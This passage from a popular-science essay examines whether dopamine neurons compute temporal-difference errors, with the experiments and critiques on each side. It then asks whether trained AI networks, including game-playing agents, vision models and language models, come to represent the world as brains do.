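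Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice, worth 1, always follows. Let γ be 1 and the fraction 0.5. We can treat the value of the time before the light as 0, because nothing announces the light, and the value after the juice is also 0. On the first trial, the light has no value yet, so the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 when it comes on and 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 when the juice arrives. The light's value then rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error is 0.5 at the light and 0.5 at the juice, and the light's value rises to 0.75. After many trials it is close to 1, so the error is close to 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the light and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the juice. If the juice then does not come, the error at that moment is about 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

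In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared this pattern with recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and got fruit juice for it.

| Situation | TD error at the light | TD error when the juice is due | What the dopamine neurons did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | +1 | Fired a short burst just after the juice |
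| After learning, with juice | +1 | 0 | Fired a burst at the light and did not respond to the juice |
| After learning, without juice | +1 | −1 | Fired a burst at the light, then fell well below their normal rate when the juice was due |

The drop in the last case is the most telling, because nothing happened at that moment for the neurons to react to. The drop came more than a second after the light, so some part of the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time. The recordings also count against the popular idea that dopamine is a pleasure chemical, since the trained monkeys still got their juice but the neurons no longer responded to it.

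Only 55 to 80% of the neurons responded in this way, depending on the experiment. They also fired briefly in response to new things that had never brought a reward, which the formula doesn't explain.

To get the timing of the drop right, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that a cue sets off a series of internal signals, one for each moment after it, each with its own adjustable weight. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a cue over time. Later critics have focused on this assumption.

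### From animal conditioning to programs and back

TD learning draws heavily on animal experiments. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome and then added a second cue. A rat that already knows a light means food, for example, learns almost nothing about a sound added to the light, even though food follows the sound every time. Psychologists call this blocking. It shows that an animal doesn't learn simply because two things happen close together.

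Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula in 1972. In its simplest form, the change in a cue's strength is a learning rate × (the reward − the total strength of all the cues present). In the example, the light has a strength of 1, the sound has a strength of 0 and the food is worth 1. The difference is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the rat learns nothing about the sound.

The Rescorla–Wagner model treats a trial as a single event and ignores timing within it, so it can't explain how an animal learns when to expect the food, or why a cue that predicts only another cue can come to produce the same response. TD learning can explain both. In the juice example, the light produces a positive error once it has a value, and the animal can learn from this error about an earlier sound that predicts the light.

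Schultz and colleagues say that data on animal behaviour originally inspired the TD algorithm. The recordings also came before the theory that explained them. *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) cites experiments that Schultz and his colleagues had published between 1990 and 1993. So psychologists described how animals learn, computer scientists turned the description into an algorithm, and theorists then recognised the algorithm in the recordings.

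If Rescorla and Wagner were roughly right about behaviour, something in the brain had to calculate an error like theirs. Finding that error in dopamine neurons therefore mainly confirms their psychological theory. It is much weaker evidence about whether an engineer who knew nothing of animals would have arrived at the same rule, so the match is not fully independent convergence.

Sutton and Barto, however, worked from behaviour and had no recordings of dopamine neurons to imitate, so the likeness is not simply a copy. The algorithm came first and changed how neuroscientists interpreted their own data, which makes it an exception to Zador and colleagues' claim that the major leaps in AI all began in neuroscience. Engineers also had their own reasons to keep TD learning, since programs that used it reached master level at backgammon and chess. In the 1950s, long before Rescorla and Wagner,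 Arthur Samuel's checkers program already adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of later ones. Anybody working on long games might therefore eventually find the general idea of comparing successive predictions, and that part of the likeness does count as convergence.

### Turning dopamine neurons on and off

Recordings can show that dopamine resembles an error signal, but not that animals learn from it. Blocking is a good test of whether they do. When an animal already expects a reward from one cue, the error should be zero when the reward arrives, so the animal should learn nothing about a new cue presented with the old one. If dopamine is the error signal, an artificial burst at the moment of the expected reward should make the animal learn about the new cue.

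Steinberg and colleagues ran this test in 2013 using optogenetics, a technique in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off with a laser. Stimulating rats' dopamine neurons was enough to undo the blocking, and the rats learned about the second cue. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, other experimenters found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons has the opposite effect and works like a negative error.

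Recordings of dopamine neurons support the same conclusion. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that the neurons didn't react when no reward followed a blocked cue, but fired when a reward did follow. In a related test, the experimenters trained a cue to signal that an expected reward would not come. When the reward then didn't come, the neurons' firing didn't drop, whereas a simple detector of missing rewards would have responded.

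These experiments are strong evidence that dopamine drives learning, but they don't show what the animal learns. In TD learning, a cue gains only value, meaning the learner stores how good a situation is but not which reward to expect. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in three experiments while the rats learned that one event followed another. The rats connected the cues with the particular events that came next, whether or not those events were rewarding, and the cues didn't gain value.

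In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (2022), Seitz, Hoang and colleagues presented rats with a cue after a reward instead of before it. The rats still learned about the cue, but not when the team silenced dopamine neurons at the change from reward to cue. The researchers concluded that dopamine acts as a general teaching signal rather than a signal of value.

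Dopamine also responds when no reward is involved. Suppose a rat hears a tone and then sees a light, and neither has ever led to reward. Every term in the TD formula is zero, so a TD learner learns nothing. Yet rats learn such pairings. If the light later comes to predict food, they also expect food after the tone. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine release in two parts of the striatum, the main input area of the basal ganglia, followed errors in predicting neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward.

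A natural way to keep the theory is to say that dopamine signals many kinds of prediction error, not only errors about reward. Learning would still be driven by error, but the brain would be more like programs that learn a model of their world. Dudhabhate and Costa treat this view as one of the leading alternatives, but Costa led the 2025 experiment, so their assessment is not neutral. The evidence also comes from overlapping teams. Geoffrey Schoenbaum co-authored both the 2025 experiment and the 2020 stimulation study, and Melissa Sharpe co-authored both the stimulation study and the one that reversed the order of cue and reward.

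### AlphaGo learned from final results

AlphaGo's value network learned from positions paired with the final result of the game, not from TD errors. This matters because the dopamine theory depends on comparing one moment with the next.

Suppose a program rates three successive positions at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 is a certain win and 0 is a loss, and then loses. With γ at 1, the TD errors are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.9. The program raises its ratings of the first two positions, because each led to a position with a higher rating, and lowers only the third. The loss affects the first two ratings only in later games, after the third rating has fallen. A program that learns from final results compares all three ratings with the loss, so the errors are −0.5, −0.8 and −0.9, and all three ratings fall after the first game.

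AlphaGo Zero also learned from final results. Its error, z − v, is the result minus the prediction. It doesn't compare predictions from successive moves, so it is closer to Rescorla and Wagner's formula than to Sutton and Barto's.

The dopamine parallel therefore fits reinforcement-learning algorithms in general better than it fits AlphaGo. DeepMind's Atari player is a closer match because it learned from the difference between successive estimates of future reward. Learning from final results works for Go because every game ends, but an animal that learned only this way would learn very little.

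### Neurons with different expectations

In ordinary TD learning, the value of a situation is a single number. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, point out that this number does not capture risk. A cue that always brings 5 drops of juice has the same value as one that brings either 0 or 10 with equal probability. Distributional reinforcement learning distinguishes the two cues by learning the whole range of possible rewards.

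One way to do this is to have many predictors that respond differently to good and bad surprises. A predictor that learns equally from both settles at 5 for the risky cue. One that learns three times as much from good surprises as from bad ones settles at 7.5, where the steps up and down balance: 3 × (10 − 7.5) = 7.5 − 0. A predictor with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, the three carry information about the spread as well as the average.

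Unlike a single value, a set of predictors can produce errors of opposite sign for the same reward. If 6 drops arrive, the optimistic predictor has a negative error and the pessimistic one a positive error. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in recordings from mice that received rewards of varying size. Neurons differed in the reward size at which they switched from a drop in firing to a burst. Those that switched at larger rewards also tended to amplify good surprises more than bad ones, as the theory requires.

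This is better evidence of convergence than the original dopamine match. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere developed distributional learning because it improved programs' performance, before anyone compared it with the recordings. Hassabis and colleagues call this validation. But the neurons may differ for other reasons. Dudhabhate and Costa describe several proposals in which dopamine neurons track different features of the situation or different kinds of reward, which would also make them give different signals about how good an outcome was.

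Three studies in *Nature* in 2025 found further differences. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues report that dopamine neurons in mice discount delayed rewards at different rates, as if each had its own γ. A reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 with a γ of 0.9 and about 0.90 with a γ of 0.99. A brain that has both values can distinguish a small reward due soon from a large one due later.

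Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues combined the two ideas in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. They found that dopamine neurons in mice, as a group, carried information about both how large a reward would be and when it would come.

The third study, *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, by Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, departs further from the original theory. It found that dopamine at the back of the striatum signalled how unexpected a mouse's own action was in the circumstances, regardless of the reward that followed. Such a signal would strengthen whatever an animal does repeatedly, and so help form habits. It is still a prediction error, but AlphaGo had no equivalent.

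### A slow learner that trains a fast one

Dopamine may also have a more indirect role. Video-game programs of the 2010s needed the equivalent of thousands of hours of play, while a person understands a new game within minutes. If dopamine changes synapses a little at a time, as TD learning suggests, that process seems too slow to explain how people learn so quickly.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex over many tasks until it can learn a new task on its own, by changing its activity without needing its synapses to change. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. Govoni and colleagues describe it as a fast loop that runs within each task, nested in a slow loop that runs across tasks.

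The DeepMind team tested the idea on simulated versions of six experiments. One was Harry Harlow's 1940s study of monkeys. A monkey saw two unfamiliar objects, only one of which brought food, and chose between them six times while their positions varied at random. Then it got a new pair. Eventually, the monkeys learned to choose at random on the first try and use the result to guide their remaining choices, ignoring whether an object was on the left or right.

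The team trained a network with internal loops on a similar task with pictures, using a standard reinforcement-learning method in place of dopamine. After they froze its weights, the network still learned which picture in a new pair brought the reward.

The simulations show that ordinary reward-driven training can produce a fast learner, but not that the prefrontal cortex became one this way. The researchers chose the network and the training method for their likeness to the brain, so only the strategy that emerged counts as convergence. That convergence is still significant because, if the researchers are right, the way an animal learns a new task may be quite different from the rule that changes its synapses. TD learning could then describe that rule well without explaining most of what makes animals quick to learn.

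### Looking back from the reward

The most direct challenge to the TD account comes from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They argue that an animal can wait until something important happens, such as a reward, and then search its memory for what came before, instead of predicting what will follow every cue. This takes less work because rewards are much rarer than cues.

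Suppose a bell rings 20 times in an hour and sugar arrives 10 times, always just after a bell. Sugar follows 50% of the bells, and a bell precedes 100% of the sugar drops. An animal that has learned the second figure can still predict how often sugar will follow a bell by multiplying that figure by the ratio of sugar drops to bells, which gives 100% × 10/20 = 50%. In the model that Jeong and colleagues propose, the animal also accounts for how often a bell would precede sugar by chance, and dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the animal to learn its causes.

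The two theories make the same predictions for most classic experiments. In simulations, the backward-looking model also reproduced blocking and the usual effects of a reward's size and probability. The team therefore designed eleven tests for which the theories' predictions should differ. They measured dopamine in mice in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for TD errors had been strongest.

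In the simplest test, mice got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The first drops were completely unexpected, so the TD error should have been largest then and should have shrunk slightly as the mice got used to getting sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, which is very hard to reconcile with the standard theory. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response apparently didn't grow because they were gradually discovering that they liked sugar.

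In most of the other tests, a cue predicted the sugar.

| What the experimenters did | What standard TD learning predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthened the delay between cue and sugar from 3 to 9 seconds for good | A smaller dopamine response to the cue | No significant change |
| Stopped giving sugar after the cue | The response disappears as the mice stop licking | The response outlasted the licking |
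| Sometimes gave a second cue before the sugar for the first had arrived | A drop in dopamine at the second cue | A rise, though a smaller one than usual |
| Gave two cues in a row before the sugar | The response to the later cue grows first | Both responses grew together at first |
| Silenced dopamine neurons from the later cue until the sugar | No learning | Every mouse learned |

The prediction about overlapping cues comes from the series of internal signals that Schultz and colleagues had assumed. In the standard version, a new cue restarts the series, so the sugar for the first cue counts as missing. A mouse that knows sugar comes 3 seconds after each cue would not make this mistake.

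Jeong and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out every version of TD learning, because a theorist can choose how to assume an animal divides its experience into situations, and some choice might fit all their results. They regard this as a weakness of the theory, since it means no experiment could refute it. They also accept that the brain may use another kind of prediction error, as their own model calculates errors about how often events happen.

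### Replies and later tests

Defenders of TD learning have used that freedom successfully before. In 2013, experimenters found that dopamine in the striatum climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the TD error should be zero. Dudhabhate and Costa explain that the theory can account for this if value rises more steeply as the animal nears the goal. Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, modified the theory differently. Their best account of dopamine combined prediction errors with the animal's beliefs about the hidden state of the task, updated by the rules of probability.

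The evidence is also disputed. Standard TD learning implies that the dopamine response moves gradually backwards from the reward to the cue during training. Jeong and colleagues saw no such movement, but Amo and colleagues had reported it earlier the same year.

Later experiments tried to separate the theories by changing contingency, which is how far a reward depends on a cue. If a mouse has learned that a tone brings sugar, extra sugar at other times weakens the connection. According to TD learning, this happens because the mouse comes to expect sugar all the time, so the tone raises its expectation less. If another cue always announces the extra sugar, the mouse should expect it only after that cue, and the tone should keep more of its effect. A learner that looks back from each reward would find that a smaller share of rewards followed the tone in both cases, so the connection should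 weaken in both.

Qian and colleagues ran this experiment and found that unannounced sugar weakened the response to the tone more than announced sugar did, as a forward-looking learner would predict. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls the conclusion premature. A mouse may come to treat two cues that lead to the same reward as alike, so that every announced drop still follows a familiar kind of cue. That would preserve the response to the tone even if the mouse learns by looking back from rewards to cues. The reply is plausible, but it gives the backward-looking theory some of the flexibility that Jeong and colleagues had criticised in its rival.

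In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng, Jeong and colleagues (2024) weakened the connection between one cue and its reward, and dopamine changed with it. Sensitivity to contingency doesn't by itself favour backward-looking learning, because a forward-looking learner can have it too.

In a stronger test, the laboratory behind the original challenge taught two groups of thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*). In daily sessions of about an hour, one group had 50 trials spaced 60 seconds apart and the other had 6 spaced 600 seconds apart. In ordinary TD learning, the theorist chooses the learning rate, and if it is the same for both groups, the mice given 50 trials a day should learn more than those given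 6.

The mice with frequent trials began to lick in anticipation after an average of 94 trials, and the others after 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials respectively. Each group had therefore spent about the same total time in training by the time it learned. The same tenfold difference appeared in mice that waited 30 seconds between trials, which needed 176 trials, and mice that waited 300 seconds, which needed 16.7. Fear learning followed the same pattern, as mice learned to fear a warning cue in a third of the trials when shocks came three times further apart.

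This follows directly from a model in which the amount learned at each reward depends on the time since the last one. TD learning could be made to match by tying its learning rate to the same interval, but the theory gives no reason to do this. The result also points to a large difference between mice and programs. AlphaGo Zero improved by playing millions of games in a few days, whereas the mice gained nothing from having ten times as many lessons in the same period. However, learning what a tone means is far simpler than learning Go, and nobody has shown that practice at a complex skill follows this rule.

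Some critics want to do more than replace one kind of error with another. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* objects to every model descended from Rescorla and Wagner's, because these models predict the strength of an association but don't explain how that strength produces behaviour. It starts instead from the rates at which rewards come with and without the cue.

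The standard TD theory is probably wrong as a complete account of dopamine. Its failures with sugar given at random, neutral cues and widely spaced trials are too varied for one small change to fix. The backward-looking alternative is not yet established, because much of the evidence for it comes from one research group. The broad idea that dopamine helps animals learn from what they did not expect has held up better than the TD formula, and psychologists had that idea before engineers did.

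### "Dopamine neurons" in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report units inside language models that behave somewhat like dopamine neurons. They mainly studied models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

To measure the value of a half-finished solution, the researchers had the model complete it several times and counted how often the answer was right. The TD error of a paragraph is the change in this success rate. If 2 out of 10 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 7 out of 10 after it, the error is +0.5. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to estimate the error from the model's internal activity, using only paragraphs that changed the success rate by more than 0.3. A probe that read fewer than 1% of the units did about as well as one that read them all. The researchers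 named those few units "dopamine neurons". In one example, such a unit's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when the model made a mistake.

Three models solved an average of 72.3% of a set of mathematics problems when the probe was used to pick the best of four possible next paragraphs at each step, compared with 66.1% when the paragraph was picked at random.

Xu and colleagues also found "value neurons", whose activity predicts whether the model will succeed. Switching off the top 1% of these in a single early layer cut one model's score from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% but barely affected its recall of facts. Switching off random units had hardly any effect on the score. The researchers call this preliminary because the chosen units might just have unusually large activity, in which case removing them would harm the model for other reasons.

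The resemblance proves less than the name suggests. The researchers trained the probe to find TD errors, so its success shows that a few units hold this information, but not that the model calculates errors by Sutton and Barto's formula. We would also expect a model that solves hard problems to have some internal sign of whether its solution is going well, because any system that performs the task may need one, however it learned.

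Dopamine matters to theories of learning because of what it does to synapses. The language models' weights stayed fixed throughout these measurements. The study shows a similarity in what the units and dopamine neurons represent, but not that the model learns from the units' activity. A test like Steinberg's would involve artificially raising that activity when nothing surprising had happened and checking whether the model learned from it. The model could learn this way without its weights changing. If Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick are right that the prefrontal cortex learns new tasks through its activity, a comparable effect in a language model would be a change in how it tackled the rest of the problem.

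## Do trained networks come to represent the world as brains do?

Representations are easier to observe than learning rules. Researchers can show the same picture to a person, a monkey and a network and record how each responds. Since 2014, such comparisons have produced some of the best-known evidence that deep networks resemble brains, and researchers have argued at length about what the resemblance means.

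### Two ways to measure a resemblance

A network layer may have thousands of units, while an experimenter may record only a few dozen neurons, and there is no reason to expect the twelfth unit to match the twelfth neuron. Researchers therefore compare whole patterns of activity.

The more common method is regression, which predicts the brain's activity from the network's. If X holds the activity of the network's units for each image, and Y the brain's responses to the same images, researchers look for the weights W that minimise

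‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second, scaled by λ, penalizes large weights, as a term in AlphaGo Zero's loss does. The researchers then use the fitted weights to predict responses to images left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

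The other method compares how the brain and the network group things. For each pair of images, researchers calculate how different the brain's two responses are, and do the same for the network. Four images, for example, make six pairs.

| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 2 | 0.2 |
| Car and truck | 3 | 0.5 |
| Cat and car | 6 | 0.9 |
| Dog and car | 7 | 0.8 |
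| Cat and truck | 8 | 1.1 |
| Dog and truck | 9 | 1.2 |

The two columns have different scales, so researchers often compare only the order of the distances. Here the two orders differ only in whether the car is closer to the cat or to the dog. Their rank correlation is 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. This method has no weights to fit, so it is less flexible than regression.

A more local measure counts how many of each image's nearest neighbours are the same in both systems. In both columns of the example, the dog's nearest neighbour is the cat and the car's is the truck, so the overlap is 100% even though the order of the distances differs.

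### What a high score establishes

A high regression score means that the network's activity contains the information in the brain's responses, in a form that a simple weighted sum can extract. This is an achievement because an image's pixels contain all its visual information, yet no weighted sum of them will reliably separate dogs from cats.

But networks with different designs can all score highly at predicting brain activity. *Diverse Deep Neural Network Models All Predict* reports that, within each visual area, every design it tested did equally well after training and fitting. In many vision networks, early layers best predict early visual areas and later layers best predict later ones, as if both systems followed the same series of steps. Yet St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain scans and found that they could predict activity in four visual areas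 without such a series (*Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*). A high score also doesn't show which learning rule the brain uses.

It is also hard to tell from a correlation what a pattern of activity represents. A unit that responds to horses may also respond to cows on a dark night. It might represent horses and respond to cows by mistake, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark". Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding between these the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the usual similarity measures cannot solve it and recommends studying how a system uses its representations in a task.

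### Object recognition in monkeys

The modern comparisons began with Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They studied the inferotemporal cortex, or IT, a late stage of the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Among the layered networks they tested, those that were better at sorting images into categories also better predicted how IT neurons responded. They then found a network that matched people on a range of recognition tasks. Its top layer predicted IT responses well, and its middle layers predicted responses in V4, an area earlier in the pathway.

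The researchers had not fitted this network's representations to any neural data. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that a network trained only to classify objects even matched the neurons better than one trained to predict them. It seemed that anything that learned to recognise objects well would develop something like IT. Layers copied from the brain are weak evidence of convergence, but the correlation between a network's skill and its match to the neurons is better evidence, because all the networks in the comparison had layers.

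Many vision scientists concluded optimistically that engineers would explain the visual cortex as they improved image recognition, and for several years the evidence supported them.

### Playing Atari in a brain scanner

Recognising objects is only part of what AlphaGo or an animal has to do. DeepMind's Atari player, the deep Q-network (DQN), is a better test because it learns from the pixels on the screen which actions bring reward. It has four hidden layers and estimates the future reward for each possible action.

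In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (2021), Cross, Cockburn and colleagues used functional MRI to scan six people while they played *Pong*, *Space Invaders* and the driving game *Enduro*. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue. Each person played for four and a half hours, split equally among the games. The researchers then fed the screens from these sessions into DQNs that had learned the games on their own.

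A simple classifier used a DQN's hidden layers to predict whether the person was moving left or right. It was correct 84% of the time in *Enduro*, 75% in *Pong* and 68% in *Space Invaders*, compared with 50% by chance. The hidden layers also predicted brain activity along the dorsal visual pathway, which guides action, and in the posterior parietal cortex, which links perception to movement. Predictions were also significant in motor and premotor areas. They were weaker in the pathway for recognising objects, the focus of most earlier studies.

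For *Pong*, the researchers also labelled the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's velocity in every frame, then used similarity matrices to compare these labels with the network's activity. The labels correlated with the DQN's last two hidden layers (0.53 and 0.55) but hardly at all with the raw pixels (0.06). In all six players, activity in visual, parietal and motor areas also correlated significantly with the labels and with those two layers.

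In *Enduro*, the sky changes colour as day turns to night, which makes no difference to how one should drive. Parts of the DQN that ignored the sky were better at predicting the parietal cortex than early visual areas. A unit type that detected cars and the edges of the road was among the best predictors in every player, while one that detected the score at the bottom of the screen was among the worst in five of the six.

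The researchers tested whether any network that processes images would do as well. They tried several alternatives, including a network that learned to compress the screens without any reward and a DQN trained on a different game. In every player but one, the DQN trained on the game being played matched the brain better than all the alternatives. The DQN for the other game had the same copied design, so the difference between the two came from learning this particular game.

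This is good evidence of convergence in representation, but the convergence is unsurprising. Playing *Pong* well requires keeping track of the ball, so two systems that play it well will both represent where the ball is, however they learned to play.

In *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026) tested whether programs that play games better also resemble the brain more. They scanned 23 people playing *Breakout*, *Space Invaders* and *Enduro* and compared the original DQN with two successors, Ape-X and SEED.

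| Player | Average score in *Breakout* | Practice | Prediction of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DQN | 43 | About 60 million frames | Significant along the dorsal pathway |
| Ape-X | 470 | About 800 million frames | Hardly better than the original DQN |
| SEED | 768 | About 40 billion frames | Clearly better, above all in parietal and premotor areas |
| People in the study | 70 | 35 minutes before scanning | |

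Playing 40 billion frames at the experiment's speed would take about 28 years. But neither practice nor skill can fully explain SEED's advantage, because Ape-X scored eleven times as high as the original DQN and predicted brain activity hardly any better. SEED also has a memory that retains information from earlier frames, and most of its advantage came from the layer after this memory. Haberland and colleagues suspect that the memory matters for the areas involved in controlling action. Their comparison can't prove this, since SEED also differs from Ape-X in its training and in receiving the reward as an input.

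Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, trained mice and reinforcement-learning networks on the same task. As the best network learned, its representations of value and policy became richer in a way that closely resembled the change in the mice. Because this match covers changes during learning, it is more informative than a comparison made only after training.

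### Does the resemblance grow with scale?

The strongest case that trained networks come to represent the world as brains do comes from a Meta study of DINOv3, the company's vision network, which learns from images without labels. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions from scratch, varying the size, the amount of training and the kind of image. They compared these with functional MRI scans of eight people who had each seen 10,000 scenes, and with magnetoencephalography recordings from four people. Magnetoencephalography measures the brain's magnetic fields and follows its activity much faster than MRI does.

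All three factors mattered. The largest network's regression score, averaged over the brain, rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it. At the best-predicted spot, the trained network scored 0.45. These scores look low partly because scans are noisy. The untrained network's score, a third of the final average, came from its design and random weights.

Size had a much smaller effect. The network with 21 million weights scored 0.096 and the one with 1.1 billion scored 0.107, so a fiftyfold increase in size raised the score by about a tenth. The larger networks improved mainly in higher areas, such as parts of the frontal cortex, and less in early visual areas.

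To test the effect of the images, the team trained three identical networks on 10 million images each. One learned from ordinary photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope pictures of cells. All three became more like the brain, but the one trained on photographs became the most like it. Raugel and colleagues suggest that photographs are closest to what human brains have had to process.

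The network came to resemble early visual areas soon after training began and the prefrontal cortex much later. The areas it matched last are those that grow most between infancy and adulthood. This could mean that networks and children learn to see in a similar order. But the scans came only from adults, and any layered system might have to learn edges and textures before anything that depends on them.

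*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a general reason to expect convergence. It proposes that networks with different designs, data and goals are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, an image and its caption are two shadows of the same scene, and a system that learns enough from either will recover the same underlying structure.

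Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision networks, although they had trained only on words. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks that solve more tasks have fewer ways to differ. They also argue that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one.

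Huh and colleagues extend this reasoning to brains, which also have to extract structure from images and sounds. If they are right, learning from the same world would explain why networks and brains match without sharing a learning rule. They also note that learners with different senses may never represent the world in exactly the same way, since touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

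The measurements behind the hypothesis have problems, though. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some common similarity scores rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. With a fixed number of images, wider layers score higher by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match (144 for two 12-layer networks, 1,600 for two 40-layer networks).

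To correct for chance similarity, researchers shuffle the images for one of the networks, so that its response to the dog might be paired with the other network's response to the truck. A real match has to exceed the similarity that remains after shuffling. After this correction, most of the growing similarity in overall structure disappeared. Vision and language networks still had the same items as nearest neighbours, but the distances between those items differed. In the earlier example, both would place the dog next to the cat, but the distances in the table would not match.

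*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between a network's performance and its similarity to other networks holds only for the nearest-neighbour measure. This leaves a weaker hypothesis, but it is still interesting because nobody taught a language model which things look alike.

### Better recognition, worse match

Networks that recognise images better are not always better models of the visual cortex, though researchers had hoped they would be. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from the inferotemporal cortex (IT) of two monkeys. They measured the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The most accurate networks had become worse at predicting the neurons' responses. A small network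 that got 74% of the images right predicted the responses as well as a much larger one that got 85% right.

The experimenters presented each picture at many positions, so the recordings also showed which parts of an image excited the neurons. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually go with faces. But in a highly accurate network, the units that best fitted these neurons often responded to the background.

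In 2025, Linsley, Feng and Serre reported the same reversal in data from Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they match neurons and behaviour. Networks matched the inferior temporal cortex (IT) better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, at which point they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that accuracy, the best matches got worse. A 2023 network that recognised images better than people do fitted IT no better than a small network from 2019.

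Linsley and colleagues think the newer networks have found ways of recognising objects that primates don't use. They used an online game to have people mark the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. The more accurate networks increasingly relied on other features, including background textures and watermarks. A watermark can help a network identify an object if most photographs of that object come from the same website.

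The decline is probably not the kind of artefact Gröger and colleagues describe. The method uses each network's best layer, which should favour the newer, deeper networks, yet they did worse. But the 2023 recordings covered only 14 images per monkey, and only neurons from regions chosen for their response to faces, so the Brain-Score results matter more.

### Can both results be right?

The Meta study and the monkey studies seem to conflict because they compared different things. Raugel and colleagues varied the size and training of one family of networks, while Linsley and colleagues compared many designs by their accuracy on ImageNet. A network can become more like the brain as it trains even if the most accurate networks are becoming less like it.

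The brain data differ as well. A functional MRI signal averages over very many neurons, so it can show broad agreement between a network and a brain area while hiding differences between individual cells. The Meta team also looked across the whole cortex and found the largest gains from size in higher areas, whereas the monkey studies examined IT. Frontal areas could become easier to predict while IT became harder.

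Training probably matters too. A network trained on ImageNet can use any clue that gets the label right, and Huh and colleagues found that extra training on ImageNet made one type of vision network less similar to language models. DINOv3 learned without labels. But labels can't be the full explanation, because the 2023 monkey study included ten networks that had also learned without them, and they followed the same downward trend.

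Together, the studies support a limited form of convergence. Learning from natural images makes a network more like a visual system, up to a point. Beyond that, greater accuracy doesn't guarantee greater resemblance, because a network can recognise pictures in ways that brains don't. Yamins and colleagues studied networks that performed about as well as people or worse, and at that level successful networks were less able to differ from the brain.

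The trade-off isn't inevitable. When the 2023 team trained six networks to rely on the image regions that people had marked as important, the networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the others and still recognised objects well. So deep networks can represent images more as primates do. But these networks became more similar by copying people, which suggests that networks may not develop the remaining similarity on their own.

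### Grid cells and the modeller's choices

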